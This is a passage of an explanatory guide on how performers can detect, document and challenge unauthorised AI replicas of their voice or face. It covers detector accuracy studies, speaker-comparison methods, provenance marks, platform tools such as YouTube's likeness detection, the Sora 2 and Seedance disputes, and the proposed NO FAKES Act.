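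Compression is one cause of the drop. Formats such as MP3 save space by discarding detail that people barely notice, which can include the traces a detector needs. *VoxENES 2026* (Sharma and Wang, 2026) tested eight free detectors on ten newer speech systems. The best had an equal error rate of 26.7% on the original files and 48.4% after MP3 compression, which is close to guessing. The test was somewhat artificial because the collection has compressed versions of only the fakes, whereas a platform compresses everything. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) found that compression can also significantly reduce the performance of detectors of fake faces.

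Editing causes other errors. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gathered suspect material that people shared in 2024. Background music cut the accuracy of audio detectors by about 18 percentage points, even after the researchers retrained them on similar material. Ready-made video detectors were 31% less accurate when a clip mixed real and fake faces. Both problems matter for performers because trailers and advertisements usually have music, and a replica may share a scene with real actors.

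A new generator can also leave traces that an older detector was not trained to recognize. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors of fake faces, all trained on an older collection of face manipulations. They measured how often each detector rated a fake clip as more likely to be fake than a real one, so guessing would score 50%. One detector fell from 94.3% on a familiar type of fake to 49.8% on videos from new generators, where the best detector scored 69.7%. Retraining the best detector on videos from one new generator raised its score above 93% for three commercial generators but left it at about 70% for a fourth. Retraining it on videos from a different generator instead produced almost no improvement on average.

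Commercial detectors usually do better than free ones because their makers keep updating them. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested several detectors in September 2025 on political images and videos from social media. The best image tool was right 93.5% of the time, and the three video tools were right between 45% and 77% of the time. Most of the videos were fake, so labelling every video fake would have been more accurate than using any of the three tools.

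Audio tools have since improved, at least on benchmarks. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper about one company's product, cites an October 2026 leaderboard on which 13 systems scored above 95%. A performer would do well to pay for a current commercial tool and ask how it performs on compressed files with music and on voices from the latest generators.

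### How software compares voices and faces

An expert can use speaker-comparison software to find out whose voice a recording copies. The software removes silences and cuts the recording into short pieces. A neural network called an encoder then turns each piece into a vector, which is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred long. Engineers train the encoder to produce more similar vectors for recordings of the same person than for recordings of different people.

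The software scores how alike two vectors are, often with cosine similarity. It multiplies the numbers in matching positions, adds the results and divides by the two vectors' lengths:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The highest possible score is 1. If each vector had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would score 0.

Someone must then choose a threshold, for example 0.70, above which the software reports a match. Lowering the threshold catches more true matches but also wrongly matches more people to someone else.

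Face comparison uses the same steps after the software finds the face and lines up features such as the eyes. The software can compare many frames of a video and combine the scores. A side view, heavy make-up or a de-ageing effect can lower the score even when both faces belong to the same person.

Voice comparisons work best when the two recordings differ in nothing except possibly the speaker. *OpenSVBench* (2026) reports an average equal error rate of 27.36% for 18 speaker-comparison systems when the genre of speech changed between recordings. Short clips, overlapping speakers and changes of microphone or distance gave rates between about 15% and 18%. In *InterBias-SV* (2026), the average error rate was 14.8% when both recordings were in a normal voice and about 21% when the speaker whispered in only one of them. An actress who wants to compare a whispered line in a horror trailer with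 her own voice would get a more reliable result from a recording of herself whispering than from a chat-show interview.

### A test on 1,168 voice actors

In July 2026, Kato's *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* tested this kind of comparison on voice actors, the people most likely to need it. It used about 63 hours of audio samples from 1,168 Japanese actors, which the actors and their agencies had published online. Many actors had recorded several styles, such as narration and dialogue.

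Kato began with only real recordings. For each clip, the software found the most similar other clip in the collection, and Kato counted how often the match belonged to a different actor. This measure has no threshold that could be changed to reduce the error.

Kato then tried several established ways of rescoring the matches. In a pool of about 500 actors, a combination of four encoders still chose the wrong actor for 2.6% of clips, and an encoder trained specifically on Japanese voice actors was wrong for 1.4%. These error rates are artificially low because the correct match could come from the same recording session, with the same microphone and style. When Kato required a different source recording, the rates rose to 13.0% and 13.9%, respectively.

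Kato concludes that no rescoring method in the study can remove the remaining error, because the vectors are too close together. The vectors for trained voices fall within a small region, and each actor's vectors spread out because actors perform in many styles. With the same rescoring, the error rate for voice actors was about two to six times the rate for members of the Japanese public.

For the second part of the study, Kato made clones with several tools and compared them with about 1,100 actors from the collection. The table shows the results of a general encoder trained on English speech and the specialist one for clones made with Seed-VC, which converts one person's speech into another person's voice. Kato set the threshold at the equal error rate for real recordings.

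| Test | General encoder | Specialist encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of a listed actor scores too low to match that actor | 32% | 18% |
| Clone of a listed actor has a different actor as its top match, above the threshold | 19% | 1.5% |
| Clone of someone not on the list matches a listed actor | 54% | 14% |
| Real recording of someone not on the list matches a listed actor | 49% | 17.5% |
| Invented voice matches a listed actor | 17% | 12% |

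The general encoder matched about half the clones of unlisted people to an actor whose voice had not been cloned. It mismatched real recordings of the same people almost as often, so most of these false matches came from similarities between different people's voices rather than from the cloning. The invented voices are the closest equivalent to a synthetic performer's, but Kato made only 60 of them, so their percentages are rough.

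A stricter threshold reduces false accusations against innocent actors but leaves more victims of cloning unidentified. When Kato tightened it for the general encoder, false accusations from clones of listed actors fell from 19.0% to 0.3%, but the share of clones recognised also fell, from 68.2% to 14.2%. With the specialist encoder, the software still recognised 57.1% and made no false accusations in that test. Anyone who commissions a voice comparison should therefore ask which language and what kind of speakers the encoder was trained on.

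The general encoder also misidentified women more often than men, getting 24.5% of women's clips wrong and 6.3% of men's, while the specialist encoder was no less accurate for women. Kato had gender labels for only 458 actors, so the gap may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

The study is also limited to one country and over-represents large agencies. The clones were made with some of the recordings that the software used to represent each actor, which probably made the clones easier to recognise. No court or platform is known to use exactly this procedure. A lawsuit usually names one actor, so an expert can compare two voices instead of searching a list of 1,100, but Kato warns that this comparison has the same threshold problems.

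### What this means for an actor who must prove copying

A low score does not clear the company that made the voice. Kato found that synthetic speech produces slightly different vectors from real speech, so even an obvious clone can score below a threshold that works for real recordings. But clones of the same actor had similar vectors, whichever tool made them. For 96% to 99% of clones, the nearest other clone was of the same actor. An expert could therefore make authorised clones of the actor and compare the suspect voice with those too. To be convincing, the test would also need clones of other actors who sound similar.

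A high score does not prove copying either. Suppose a suspect recording scores 0.72 for similarity to an actress's voice. An expert finds that 60% of known clones of her voice score at least that high, as do 5% of recordings of other actors in the same line of work. A score that high is therefore 12 times as likely from a clone of her voice as from another actor. But in a profession of 1,100 people, about 55 others would also score that high, so she still needs evidence that the recording copies her voice rather than one of theirs.

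Voice actors have particular difficulty proving that a voice is theirs, because the vocal range that gets them work also makes them hard to identify. Kato cites a study by Yamamoto and colleagues of ten female voice actors performing five character styles. The equal error rate was 2.6% when the two recordings being compared were in the same style and 25.1% when the styles differed.

Sound-alikes are even harder to identify. If a company licenses a clone of one actor who naturally sounds like another, both may score highly in a voice comparison, which then cannot show which of them the company recorded. This is a possibility in the radio host David Greene's dispute with Google, which says it hired someone else.

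If the sound-alike is human, an AI detector should classify the voice as real. That result does not help the company where the law also forbids deliberate human imitation, as it does in California under *Midler*. Even experts may not be able to tell a human imitation from an AI one. Chandra and colleagues write that audio from a highly skilled impersonator can be impossible to distinguish from AI audio without tracing its source.

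Listeners make mistakes about identity too. In another experiment that Kato cites, Hayashi and colleagues asked 798 regular viewers of an online performer to compare acted voices. When one of the voices was the performer's, 56% accepted a different speaker as the same person. Legal tests based on public recognition will therefore sometimes favour an actor whom nobody copied. Kato recommends using comparison software to choose recordings for people to check, not to trigger automatic takedowns.

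### Searching a million uploads

An error rate that seems low for one recording can produce far more false alarms than correct detections when a whole platform is searched. If 100 of 1,000,000 uploads are unauthorised replicas, a detector that catches 95% of the replicas and wrongly flags 1% of everything else will flag 95 replicas and 9,999 other uploads.

| | Uploads | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised replicas | 100 | 95 |
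| Everything else | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Fewer than 1% of the flags are correct. If a person needs two minutes to check each one, finding the 95 real cases takes about 336 hours. Automatic removal would take down roughly 105 videos by mistake for every replica. The same calculation applies to platforms' likeness-matching services, which look for the faces of people who have enrolled.

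Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few replicas. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.01% of innocent uploads instead of 1%, it would produce about 100 false alarms, and nearly half its flags would be correct. Catching all 100 replicas at the original false-alarm rate would still leave about 99% of flags wrong.

The same detector is far more useful when someone already has reason to suspect a clip. If a performer's fans send her 200 suspicious clips and half are replicas, the detector would flag 95 of the replicas and, on average, one genuine clip. She can give some weight to a positive result on a clip she already had good reason to doubt, but a platform should not treat the same result from an untargeted search as proof.

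The example also assumes that a detector can recognise unauthorised replicas. No detector can do this from the file alone, because a licensed clone and an unauthorised one may sound identical. The platform would have to know what the performer had agreed to.

### Watermarks and provenance data

Companies can make detection easier by marking their output with provenance data, a signed record that travels with the file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Software that follows it creates a manifest of how the file was made or edited and links it to the content with a digital signature. If anyone later changes the content or the manifest, the signature no longer matches.

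A valid manifest shows who signed the record and that nobody has altered the file since, but it does not prove that a performer consented. A company could clone an actor without permission and truthfully sign the file as AI-generated.

Files easily lose their manifests, so a missing manifest does not prove that a file is synthetic or authentic. Kato notes that converting a file to another format routinely removes the manifest, and that methods for reconnecting audio to a lost manifest are not yet reliable. Recording a video from a screen also produces a copy without the original manifest.

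A watermark is a pattern of tiny changes that the generator makes to the sound or picture itself. People should not notice the changes, but matching software looks for the pattern. Finding it is good evidence that the file came from a generator that uses that watermark. It does not identify the user or the person copied unless the mark also carries that information. Watermarks such as AudioSeal survive format conversion better than manifests do, though heavy editing or re-recording can damage them.

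Makers of voice-synthesis software increasingly use C2PA, according to Kato, and some add their own watermarks. The European Union's labelling duty gives them another reason to do so. But marks appear only if a generator's maker or user chooses to apply them. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer may be able to switch the watermark off, and a person trying to pass a replica off as real has a strong reason to. Lin and colleagues warn that labels could also mislead viewers into trusting anything unlabelled.

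Marks are therefore most useful to honest companies. A studio can use them to show that it made an authorised replica, and a performer can sometimes use them to trace a careless infringer to a particular service.

### Evidence a performer should collect

A performer should save the material before complaining, because the uploader may delete it. If the site allows it, downloading the file is better than recording the screen, since the download may keep a manifest and has usually lost less detail. A lawyer or expert can calculate the file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, to show later that the file is unchanged.

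The original source can be better evidence than any score from detection software. Chandra and colleagues labelled suspect media partly by searching for the original picture or quotation and comparing the two. If an actress finds an old interview with the same clothes, background and gestures but different words, she can show that the footage is of her and that someone changed it. A voice clone that speaks new lines may have no such original, which is one reason voice cases depend more on documents.

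| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded file, web address, date and account name | What someone published, where and when | Who made it, if the account is anonymous |
| Saved page with prices, advertisements and view counts | Commercial use and how many people it reached | Whether the voice or face is a copy |
| Original footage or recording | That the new version is altered, and what it came from | Whether the performer agreed to the change |
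| Contracts, call sheets and messages with clients | What the performer recorded and which uses she allowed | Whether the suspect file came from those recordings |
| Results from two or three current detectors | Support for the claim that the file is synthetic | Whom it copies |
| Voice or face comparison that includes similar performers | How unusual the resemblance is | Whether the resemblance is a coincidence |
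| Unprompted messages from people who recognised her | That members of the public can identify her | Whether the maker intended it |
| Manifest or watermark | Which company or tool produced the file | Whether she consented |
| The maker's prompts, reference files and casting notes | Whether the maker used or deliberately imitated her | Little, if the records are complete |

Messages from strangers saying that a clip sounds like a performer are stronger evidence if they arrive before she says anything in public. Once she has posted the clip and asked whether it sounds like her, listeners know which answer she expects. For the same reason, an expert running a listening test should include similar voices and not tell the listeners which performer the dispute involves.

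The best proof of copying is in the records of the company that made the synthetic voice or face, but a performer usually has to sue to get them. Her first letter should ask the company to keep its prompts, training files, reference recordings and messages about choosing the voice. She may already have some of this evidence, such as the Fiverr messages that Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage used against Lovo.

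## Stopping an unauthorised replica on AI services, on platforms and in court

An AI company can refuse to generate a performer's face or voice. When the refusal works, nobody has to find the video, prove whom it shows or ask a website to remove it. OpenAI promised this kind of protection for Sora 2, the video generator and social app it launched on 30 September 2025, but it failed during the launch.

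### Sora 2

Under the rules in OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), a person could add their face and voice to the Sora app as a "character" (at first called a "cameo"), choose who could use it and withdraw permission at any time. They could also see and delete every video containing their character, including other users' unpublished drafts. OpenAI said it would take measures to block depictions of public figures who had not joined. Some celebrities were happy to take part. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, a University of Miami law review article, gives the example of the boxer and influencer Jake Paul, who let the public make videos of him.

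Users of OpenAI's Sora 2 generated the face and voice of Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, without his consent, and he took the problem to SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October 2025 Cranston, the union, OpenAI and talent agencies issued a joint statement in which OpenAI "expressed regret for these unintentional generations", according to Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025). OpenAI strengthened its blocks and promised to answer future complaints "expeditiously". TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* quotes the union's president, Sean Astin, calling this a "positive resolution". Cranston got this result in about three weeks without suing, but few actors are as famous or have as much help.

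Unauthorised replicas are hard to block reliably. A filter that rejects prompts containing an actor's name misses prompts that describe the actor's best-known role instead. Software can also compare the finished frames with reference pictures, but the company needs pictures of everyone it protects, and face matching makes mistakes.

Under OpenAI's policy, living performers had to agree before their likenesses could be used, but a dead person's estate had to notice the problem and ask OpenAI to stop. After complaints from the family of Martin Luther King Jr., the company tightened its limits on historical figures but said there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting them, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025).

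By March 2026, users could also upload photographs of real people if they declared that everyone pictured had consented. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) explains that videos made from these photographs had stricter limits than characters did, and that OpenAI still tried to block public figures. But blocking public figures does little to protect an actor too little known for the software to recognise, and someone willing to copy that actor without permission would probably also make a false declaration.

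The day after publishing those rules, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributes the decision to Sora's use of computing power and OpenAI's wish to narrow its focus. The app and website closed on 26 April. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the closing date for the API, through which other companies' software used the model. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the company planned to bring Sora back.

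Closing a service does not remove copies people have already downloaded or posted elsewhere. *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (Field, 2026) reports that civil-society critics objected to the lack of redress for "reverberating" harms. OpenAI said it would permanently delete users' data after any final chance to export it. The deletion could destroy the prompts and account records that show who made a clip, so a performer who needs them should ask a closing service to preserve them straight away.

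### Seedance 2.0

ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 in February 2026, and within days users had made clips of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt. Some of the model's celebrity and superhero scenes drew millions of views, according to LexisNexis. TheWrap's *Disney Hits ByteDance With Cease-and-Desist* reports that Disney sent a letter demanding that ByteDance stop using its characters, and that SAG-AFTRA joined the studios in condemning the model. On 20 February the Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios, sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter, the association's first to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). ByteDance said it was taking steps to "strengthen current safeguards".

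The studios' letters protect actors only indirectly. Disney can object to a video of Darth Vader, but it does not own Tom Cruise's face, and a video of Cruise and Pitt fighting as themselves may contain no studio character.

A European Commission intellectual property helpdesk (2026) identified two questions in the dispute: what ByteDance had trained the model on, and what safeguards stopped users from generating close copies. The safeguards matter more to actors, because a user can supply a photograph of someone who does not appear in the training data.

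The Decoder's *Bytedance's Seedance 2.0 is so good at copying Disney characters* warns that enforcing copyright against a Chinese company may be nearly impossible. This is probably too pessimistic about ByteDance, which is large and wants customers abroad, so it has something to lose in foreign courts. But the letters did not end the product, and ByteDance launched Seedance 2.5 five months later.

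Letters and filters do not affect someone who runs an open model on their own computer. If that person posts the result on a platform, the performer's next chance to stop it is there.

### YouTube's likeness detection

Working with the talent agency CAA, YouTube developed a system for finding AI copies of people's faces. In October 2025, it opened the system to creators who share in its advertising revenue. Actors and other entertainers became eligible in April 2026 and do not need a YouTube channel, according to YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* (2026). All adult creators became eligible in May 2026. The service is still experimental and is unavailable in some countries.

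To enrol in YouTube's likeness detection, a creator agrees to biometric searches and submits a government photo ID and a short video of their face. Verification can take five days. YouTube uses the video and images from the creator's own uploads to make a template, a mathematical description of the face. According to *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026), the software checks each new upload against the enrolled templates once and does not search older videos.

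YouTube lists possible matches, which the performer can filter by number of views. For each one, she can request removal on privacy grounds, file a copyright request if the video reuses footage she owns, or leave the video up. Some matches are genuine clips of her, and YouTube will not grant privacy requests to remove those.

After a privacy complaint, the uploader has 48 hours to edit or delete the video before YouTube reviews it, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube will remove videos that include “realistic” genAI recreations of people’s faces*. YouTube then considers whether the video is parody or satire, whether the uploader disclosed the use of AI, and whether a well-known person appears to be doing something sensitive, such as committing a crime or endorsing a product. An actress therefore has a better chance of getting a fake advertisement removed than a comedy sketch.

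Since August 2026 a match can also lead to a "likeness claim", which can block a video completely. The uploader can dispute it on four grounds, as Rijo (2026) reports in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*:

- The person consented.
- The video is parody, satire or in the public interest.
- The footage is real.
- The person does not appear in the video.

A likeness claim does not add a strike to the uploader's channel. In its announcement, YouTube did not say what share of disputes succeed or whether a person reviews every dispute.

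Voices have had less protection than faces. On 4 December 2026 YouTube began introducing a tool that finds AI copies of singing voices, as Diab (2026) announced in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*. YouTube also planned to add speaking voices later in 2026 to make its matches more accurate, according to Stout in *Made on YouTube 2026*. That may help screen actors more than audiobook narrators, whose clones come with no face to match. Narrators can still report videos they find themselves.

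A singer who chooses to leave a copy up cannot yet take a share of what it earns. *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music* (Flynn, 2026) contrasts this with Content ID, YouTube's older copyright system, which lets rights holders earn money from matching videos.

Performers must provide a good deal of personal data to use the service. YouTube keeps a person's legal name, verification video and face template for up to three years after they last signed in, unless they turn the feature off sooner. It stores information from the person's ID in a separate payments profile, and may show a still from the video to the staff who review removal requests. YouTube needs separate permission to use the templates to improve the detection software.

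Creators have reacted badly to the demand for government ID, TechRadar reports. Without it, though, an impostor could enrol as a famous actor and file requests in the actor's name. The software checks every face in a video for matches, so it also scans people who never enrolled, including children. YouTube says it discards those scans immediately.

YouTube has not published the number of removals. YouTube executive Amjad Hanif said that most matches were "fairly benign or additive to their overall business", according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026). eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities* quotes the company describing removals as "very small". Removals may be few because harmful copies are rare, because the software misses many of them, or because YouTube refuses many requests. Separate figures for matches,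 requests and refusals would help show which.

### Arbitration

If the replica is in a film whose producer signed the SAG-AFTRA contract, the union can take the producer to arbitration, but it can seek only money.

Suppose a producer uses a replica of an actress in a scene she refused to allow, and the scene would have taken her two days to shoot. If the award covered only her lost pay at the union minimum, she would receive $2,566 and the scene would stay in the film. To recover more, she would have to prove greater damage. A producer who had already finished an expensive scene might prefer paying the award to losing the scene.

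An actress who wants the scene removed would have to bring a state-law claim in court. The producer would probably argue that the dispute depends on the meaning of the union contract and belongs in arbitration.

### Lawsuits and takedown laws

A court can award damages and also order someone to stop using a replica. Judges are more willing to issue that order quickly against an advertisement than against a film, because blocking a film before a full hearing raises a serious First Amendment problem.

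Lawsuits are also slow and risky. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage waited 14 months for the first major ruling in their case against Lovo, and the company filed for bankruptcy before any trial. In California, the loser of a claim under the publicity statute pays the winner's legal fees, so an actor with a doubtful case could have to pay both sides' fees.

Suing the platform is often harder than suing the uploader. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, with an exception for intellectual property claims. In 2007 the Ninth Circuit held that this exception covers only federal rights, so it does not apply to the state right of publicity. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and nearby states, disagreed in 2021. It let the Philadelphia newsreader Karen Hepp sue Facebook over a dating advertisement that used her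 picture.

Copyright law has a faster procedure, but the performer often cannot use it herself. If a replica video contains footage from a film, the copyright owner, usually the studio, can send the platform a takedown notice. If the uploader sends a counter-notice, the platform generally restores the video after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Donald Trump signed in May 2025, sets a much shorter deadline but covers only intimate images. It criminalises knowingly publishing such images of someone without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty. An actress can use the act against a fake sex scene, but not against a fake advertisement that shows her clothed.

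### Trademarks

Matthew McConaughey has tried using trademark law to protect his likeness. By January 2026 the US trademark office had approved eight of his applications, including ones for short video clips and a recording of his catchphrase "Alright, alright, alright", the Wall Street Journal reported. His lawyers hoped that the trademarks would let them threaten a federal lawsuit against people who misuse his likeness, but one of them admitted that he did not know what a court would decide.

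His doubt is reasonable, because a trademark tells buyers who is behind a product and does not give McConaughey ownership of his face. He would have a good claim against an advertiser that used a clone of the catchphrase to suggest he endorsed a car, but a much weaker one against a fan's comic video that sells nothing. Even if he sued a company that sells voice clones, a court might follow the Lovo ruling and treat the voice as the product rather than the brand.

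### Comparing the routes

Apart from the 48-hour legal deadline, the times below are rough.

| Route | Speed | Cost to the performer | Who can use it | What it can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to an AI service | Days or weeks | Low | Anyone, though fame helps | A block on new copies from that service |
| YouTube likeness request | Up to 5 days to enrol, then 48 hours for the uploader before a review | Time, ID and face data | Enrolled adults in supported countries | Removal of a video |
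| Copyright notice | Often days | Low | The copyright owner, often a studio | Removal, unless the uploader objects and the owner does not sue |
| TAKE IT DOWN request | 48 hours | Low | People shown in intimate images | Removal, including of identical copies the platform can find |
| Union arbitration | Months or longer | Usually low, because the union brings the case | Performers covered by the contract | Money |
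| State-law suit | Weeks for an emergency order, often years for a judgment | High | Depends on the state | Money and an order to stop |
| Trademark suit | Similar to a state-law suit | High, plus the cost of any registration | Performers whose name, voice or image works as a brand | Money and an order to stop, if buyers are likely to be misled |

### A repost from abroad

Suppose an anonymous account posts a YouTube video in which a digital replica of an American actress recommends a diet pill. YouTube's software finds the video, she asks for its removal, and YouTube takes it down within a week. By then the same person has posted it on a foreign video site whose operator ignores her emails.

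YouTube's decision has no effect on the other site. The maker used an open model, so there is no AI service to complain to. The union cannot start arbitration because the uploader never signed its contract, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not apply because the video is not intimate.

She can still sue the unknown uploader and ask a judge to order YouTube to hand over the account records. In this case the records lead to a disposable email address and a connection that hides the user's location. Even if she wins because nobody defends the case, she has no one to collect damages from, and the foreign site may ignore an American court order.

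The company selling the pill is a better target because it has to take payments and deliver a product. If it has an office or a bank account in the United States, her lawyer can pursue it there. Otherwise, she can ask payment companies to stop serving the seller and search engines to stop listing the video, but the video may stay online indefinitely.

### Who should do the policing

Platforms argue that they handle too many uploads to judge every likeness correctly, and that strict removal rules would take down lawful speech. YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* defends keeping parody and satire online even when they criticise world leaders. Automated removal would take down more lawful speech, because even an accurate detector wrongly flags many videos for every real replica when it searches a whole platform.

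A mistaken copyright removal can be hard for an uploader to reverse. In October 2026, Media Nov Records told YouTube that it owned the musician Samantha Shokin's recording of an old Bulgarian folk song. YouTube took down her video, put a strike on her channel and rejected both of her appeals, according to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026). The company dropped its claim within minutes of an email from a reporter. Likeness claims carry no strikes, but a wrongly blocked uploader still depends on YouTube taking the appeal seriously.

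Performers reply that platforms and AI companies leave them to deal with a problem they did not create. Crabtree-Ireland told NPR that rights holders could not feasibly find every use of their material (Michigan Public, 2025). *Forgiveness Before Permission* criticises OpenAI for releasing Sora first and then making individuals and estates "scour the internet" for misuse. Unlike stars, who can pay someone to do this, background actors have to search between jobs.

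The performers have the better argument about who should search for replicas, because the platform already has the uploads and the software. But the performer still has to tell the platform whether she agreed to a video, since the file cannot show that. YouTube's system divides the work roughly this way, but it does not search older videos, and performers must decide what to do about every match. YouTube could reduce that work by letting a performer list the replicas she has authorised and by sending other apparent advertisements straight to a human reviewer. Satire could stay up until the reviewer had watched it.

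## What the proposed NO FAKES Act would do, and the objections to it

The NO FAKES Act (Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act) is a bill in the US Congress that would give every person, famous or not, a federal right to decide who may publish digital replicas of their voice or appearance. An actress in a state with weak protection could sue under it in federal court. She could also ask a website to remove a replica without suing.

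Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, a law firm alert, lists four versions of the act: a discussion draft in 2023, bills in 2024 and 2025, and the current bill (S. 4591 in the Senate and H.R. 8915 in the House). Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, introduced the current version on 20 May 2026. In June the Senate Judiciary Committee replaced the entire text, so some summaries from May are out of date. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) contains both texts, with the committee's version second.

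### Which copies the bill covers

The bill defines a digital replica as a "newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic" representation that people can readily identify as a particular person's voice or appearance. It must show something the person did not do, or change the fundamental character of something they did. Remixing and remastering that the copyright holder has authorised do not count, so a studio can still clean up the sound of an old film.

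The bill's definition of a digital replica excludes cartoons and crude fakes because it requires a "highly realistic" likeness, and it excludes human impersonators because the likeness must be "computer-generated". A singer whose voice is imitated by another singer, as Bette Midler's was, would still have to rely on state law. The sponsors could have covered anything that brings a person to mind, as the court did in Vanna White's case over a robot, but that could have allowed federal lawsuits over the use of a wig and a game-show set.

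The bill covers an invented performer only if it looks or sounds like a real person. Under an exception the committee added, a publisher is not liable if the resemblance is "purely coincidental" and the real person either has no public recognition or has a voice or face without commercial value. The exception therefore does not protect a publisher whose invented performer happens to resemble a star.

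If a video generator accidentally gives a waiter the face of a well-known character actor, the studio would not be liable at first, because the bill requires it to know that it is publishing an unauthorised replica. Once the actor complains, the studio could hardly deny knowing, and it would have to withdraw or change the scene as soon as feasible. A notice in the credits that any resemblance is accidental would not count as evidence. Under the Hollywood contract, the waiter might be neither a replica nor a synthetic performer, so the bill would help an actor whom the contract might not protect.

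### A right to license but not to sell

The right is property, but nobody can sell it during their lifetime. The committee added that creditors cannot take it in a bankruptcy. These limits stop an actor who is short of money from permanently giving up control of her likeness, though she might get a larger payment if she could sell the right, as an author can sell a copyright.

A performer can license the right for up to 10 years at a time. The licence must be in writing and include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and she must sign it herself. The May text would have let an authorised representative sign for her. A licence from someone under 18 needs a court's approval, lasts no more than five years and ends when the performer turns 18.

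When a licence ends, the company can keep using finished work on the licence's terms, but it needs a new licence for new performances by the replica. A studio that puts a replica in a film in year nine of a licence can still show the film in year thirty. Without this rule, the studio would have to re-edit or withdraw the film when the licence ended, and few producers would finance a film under that condition.

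The limits on licences do not apply where a union contract covering digital replicas governs the licence. SAG-AFTRA members would therefore keep their contract's rules, which have no 10-year limit but generally require consent for each production.

### Ten years after death, or seventy

Heirs would hold the right for 10 years after the person's death. They could then renew it for five years at a time, up to a total of 70 years, by filing a notice with the Copyright Office. For each renewal, they would have to show authorised public use of the person's voice or likeness in the previous two years. Keeping the right for the full 70 years would take 12 renewals.

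The renewal requirement is meant to end protection for likenesses that nobody is using, so that a film-maker doesn't have to trace the great-grandchildren of a forgotten comedian. But the committee made the test easy to pass. A film or recording on sale counts as use if people can readily identify the person in it, so one old film on a streaming service would be enough. California's fixed term of 70 years needs no renewals, but it protects forgotten performers for as long as famous ones.

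The bill would also cover some people who died long ago. If someone died at least 10 years before it became law, the heirs would have until 90 days after it took effect to register the rights. Marilyn Monroe died in 1962, has no protection under the California or New York statutes, and still has films on sale. Whoever holds her rights could register them and keep renewing until 2032.

### Who is liable, and for how much

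The Free Speech Coalition, the adult film industry's trade association, says in *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)* that anyone who creates a replica without permission could face a lawsuit. But the bill itself covers making a replica available to the public, not creating one, so a student who clones a star's voice and never shares the result would not be liable. A ban on creation would stop some replicas earlier, but it would also cover private experiments that harm nobody.

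The bill would also make a company liable for offering a product that it designed mainly to copy specifically identified people without permission, that has little other commercial use, or that it markets for that purpose. This would cover an app for cloning named singers but not a general video generator, and the bill would free the generator's maker from liability for replicas that users publish.

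The act would therefore not have forced OpenAI to block Bryan Cranston's face in Sora 2. But users also watched each other's videos in the Sora app, so OpenAI would probably have had to answer removal requests there. Congress could instead require every generator to check for consent. That would stop more copies before anyone saw them, but the checks would have the same weaknesses as face and voice matching.

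A website that hosts users' uploads would become liable only after it receives a valid notice or a court order, or if it deliberately avoids receiving one. It wouldn't have to search for replicas, but after a notice it would have to remove later uploads that match the video's "digital fingerprint". If the site uses a hash, which changes whenever the file does, someone could get around this by trimming a second off the end. The site would also remove the unaltered video when a critic reposts it to condemn it.

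A successful claimant can recover her losses plus the defendant's profits from the replica, or the following minimum if it is higher.

| Defendant | Minimum for each work |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 |
| A company that is not an online service | $25,000 |
| An online service that made a good-faith effort to follow the removal procedure | $25,000 |
| An online service that made no such effort | $5,000 for each copy, display or transmission, up to $750,000 |

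A court could also order the defendant to stop, and could add punitive damages for wilful violations. The claimant would have three years to sue from when she discovered, or should have discovered, the replica. A performer suing under New York law generally has one year.

The bill would also let a performer subpoena a website to identify an anonymous user who posted a replica of her. A court clerk would have to issue the subpoena if the paperwork was in order. Because the bill classes the new right as intellectual property, Section 230 would not shield websites from claims under the act. Appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230 shields websites from state right-of-publicity claims.

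### News, documentaries and satire

The bill lists the uses that need no consent:

- news, public affairs and sports coverage to which the replica is relevant
- documentary, historical and biographical portrayals of the person as themselves, even partly fictional ones
- commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody
- fleeting or negligible uses
- advertisements for works in these categories, if the replica is relevant to the work

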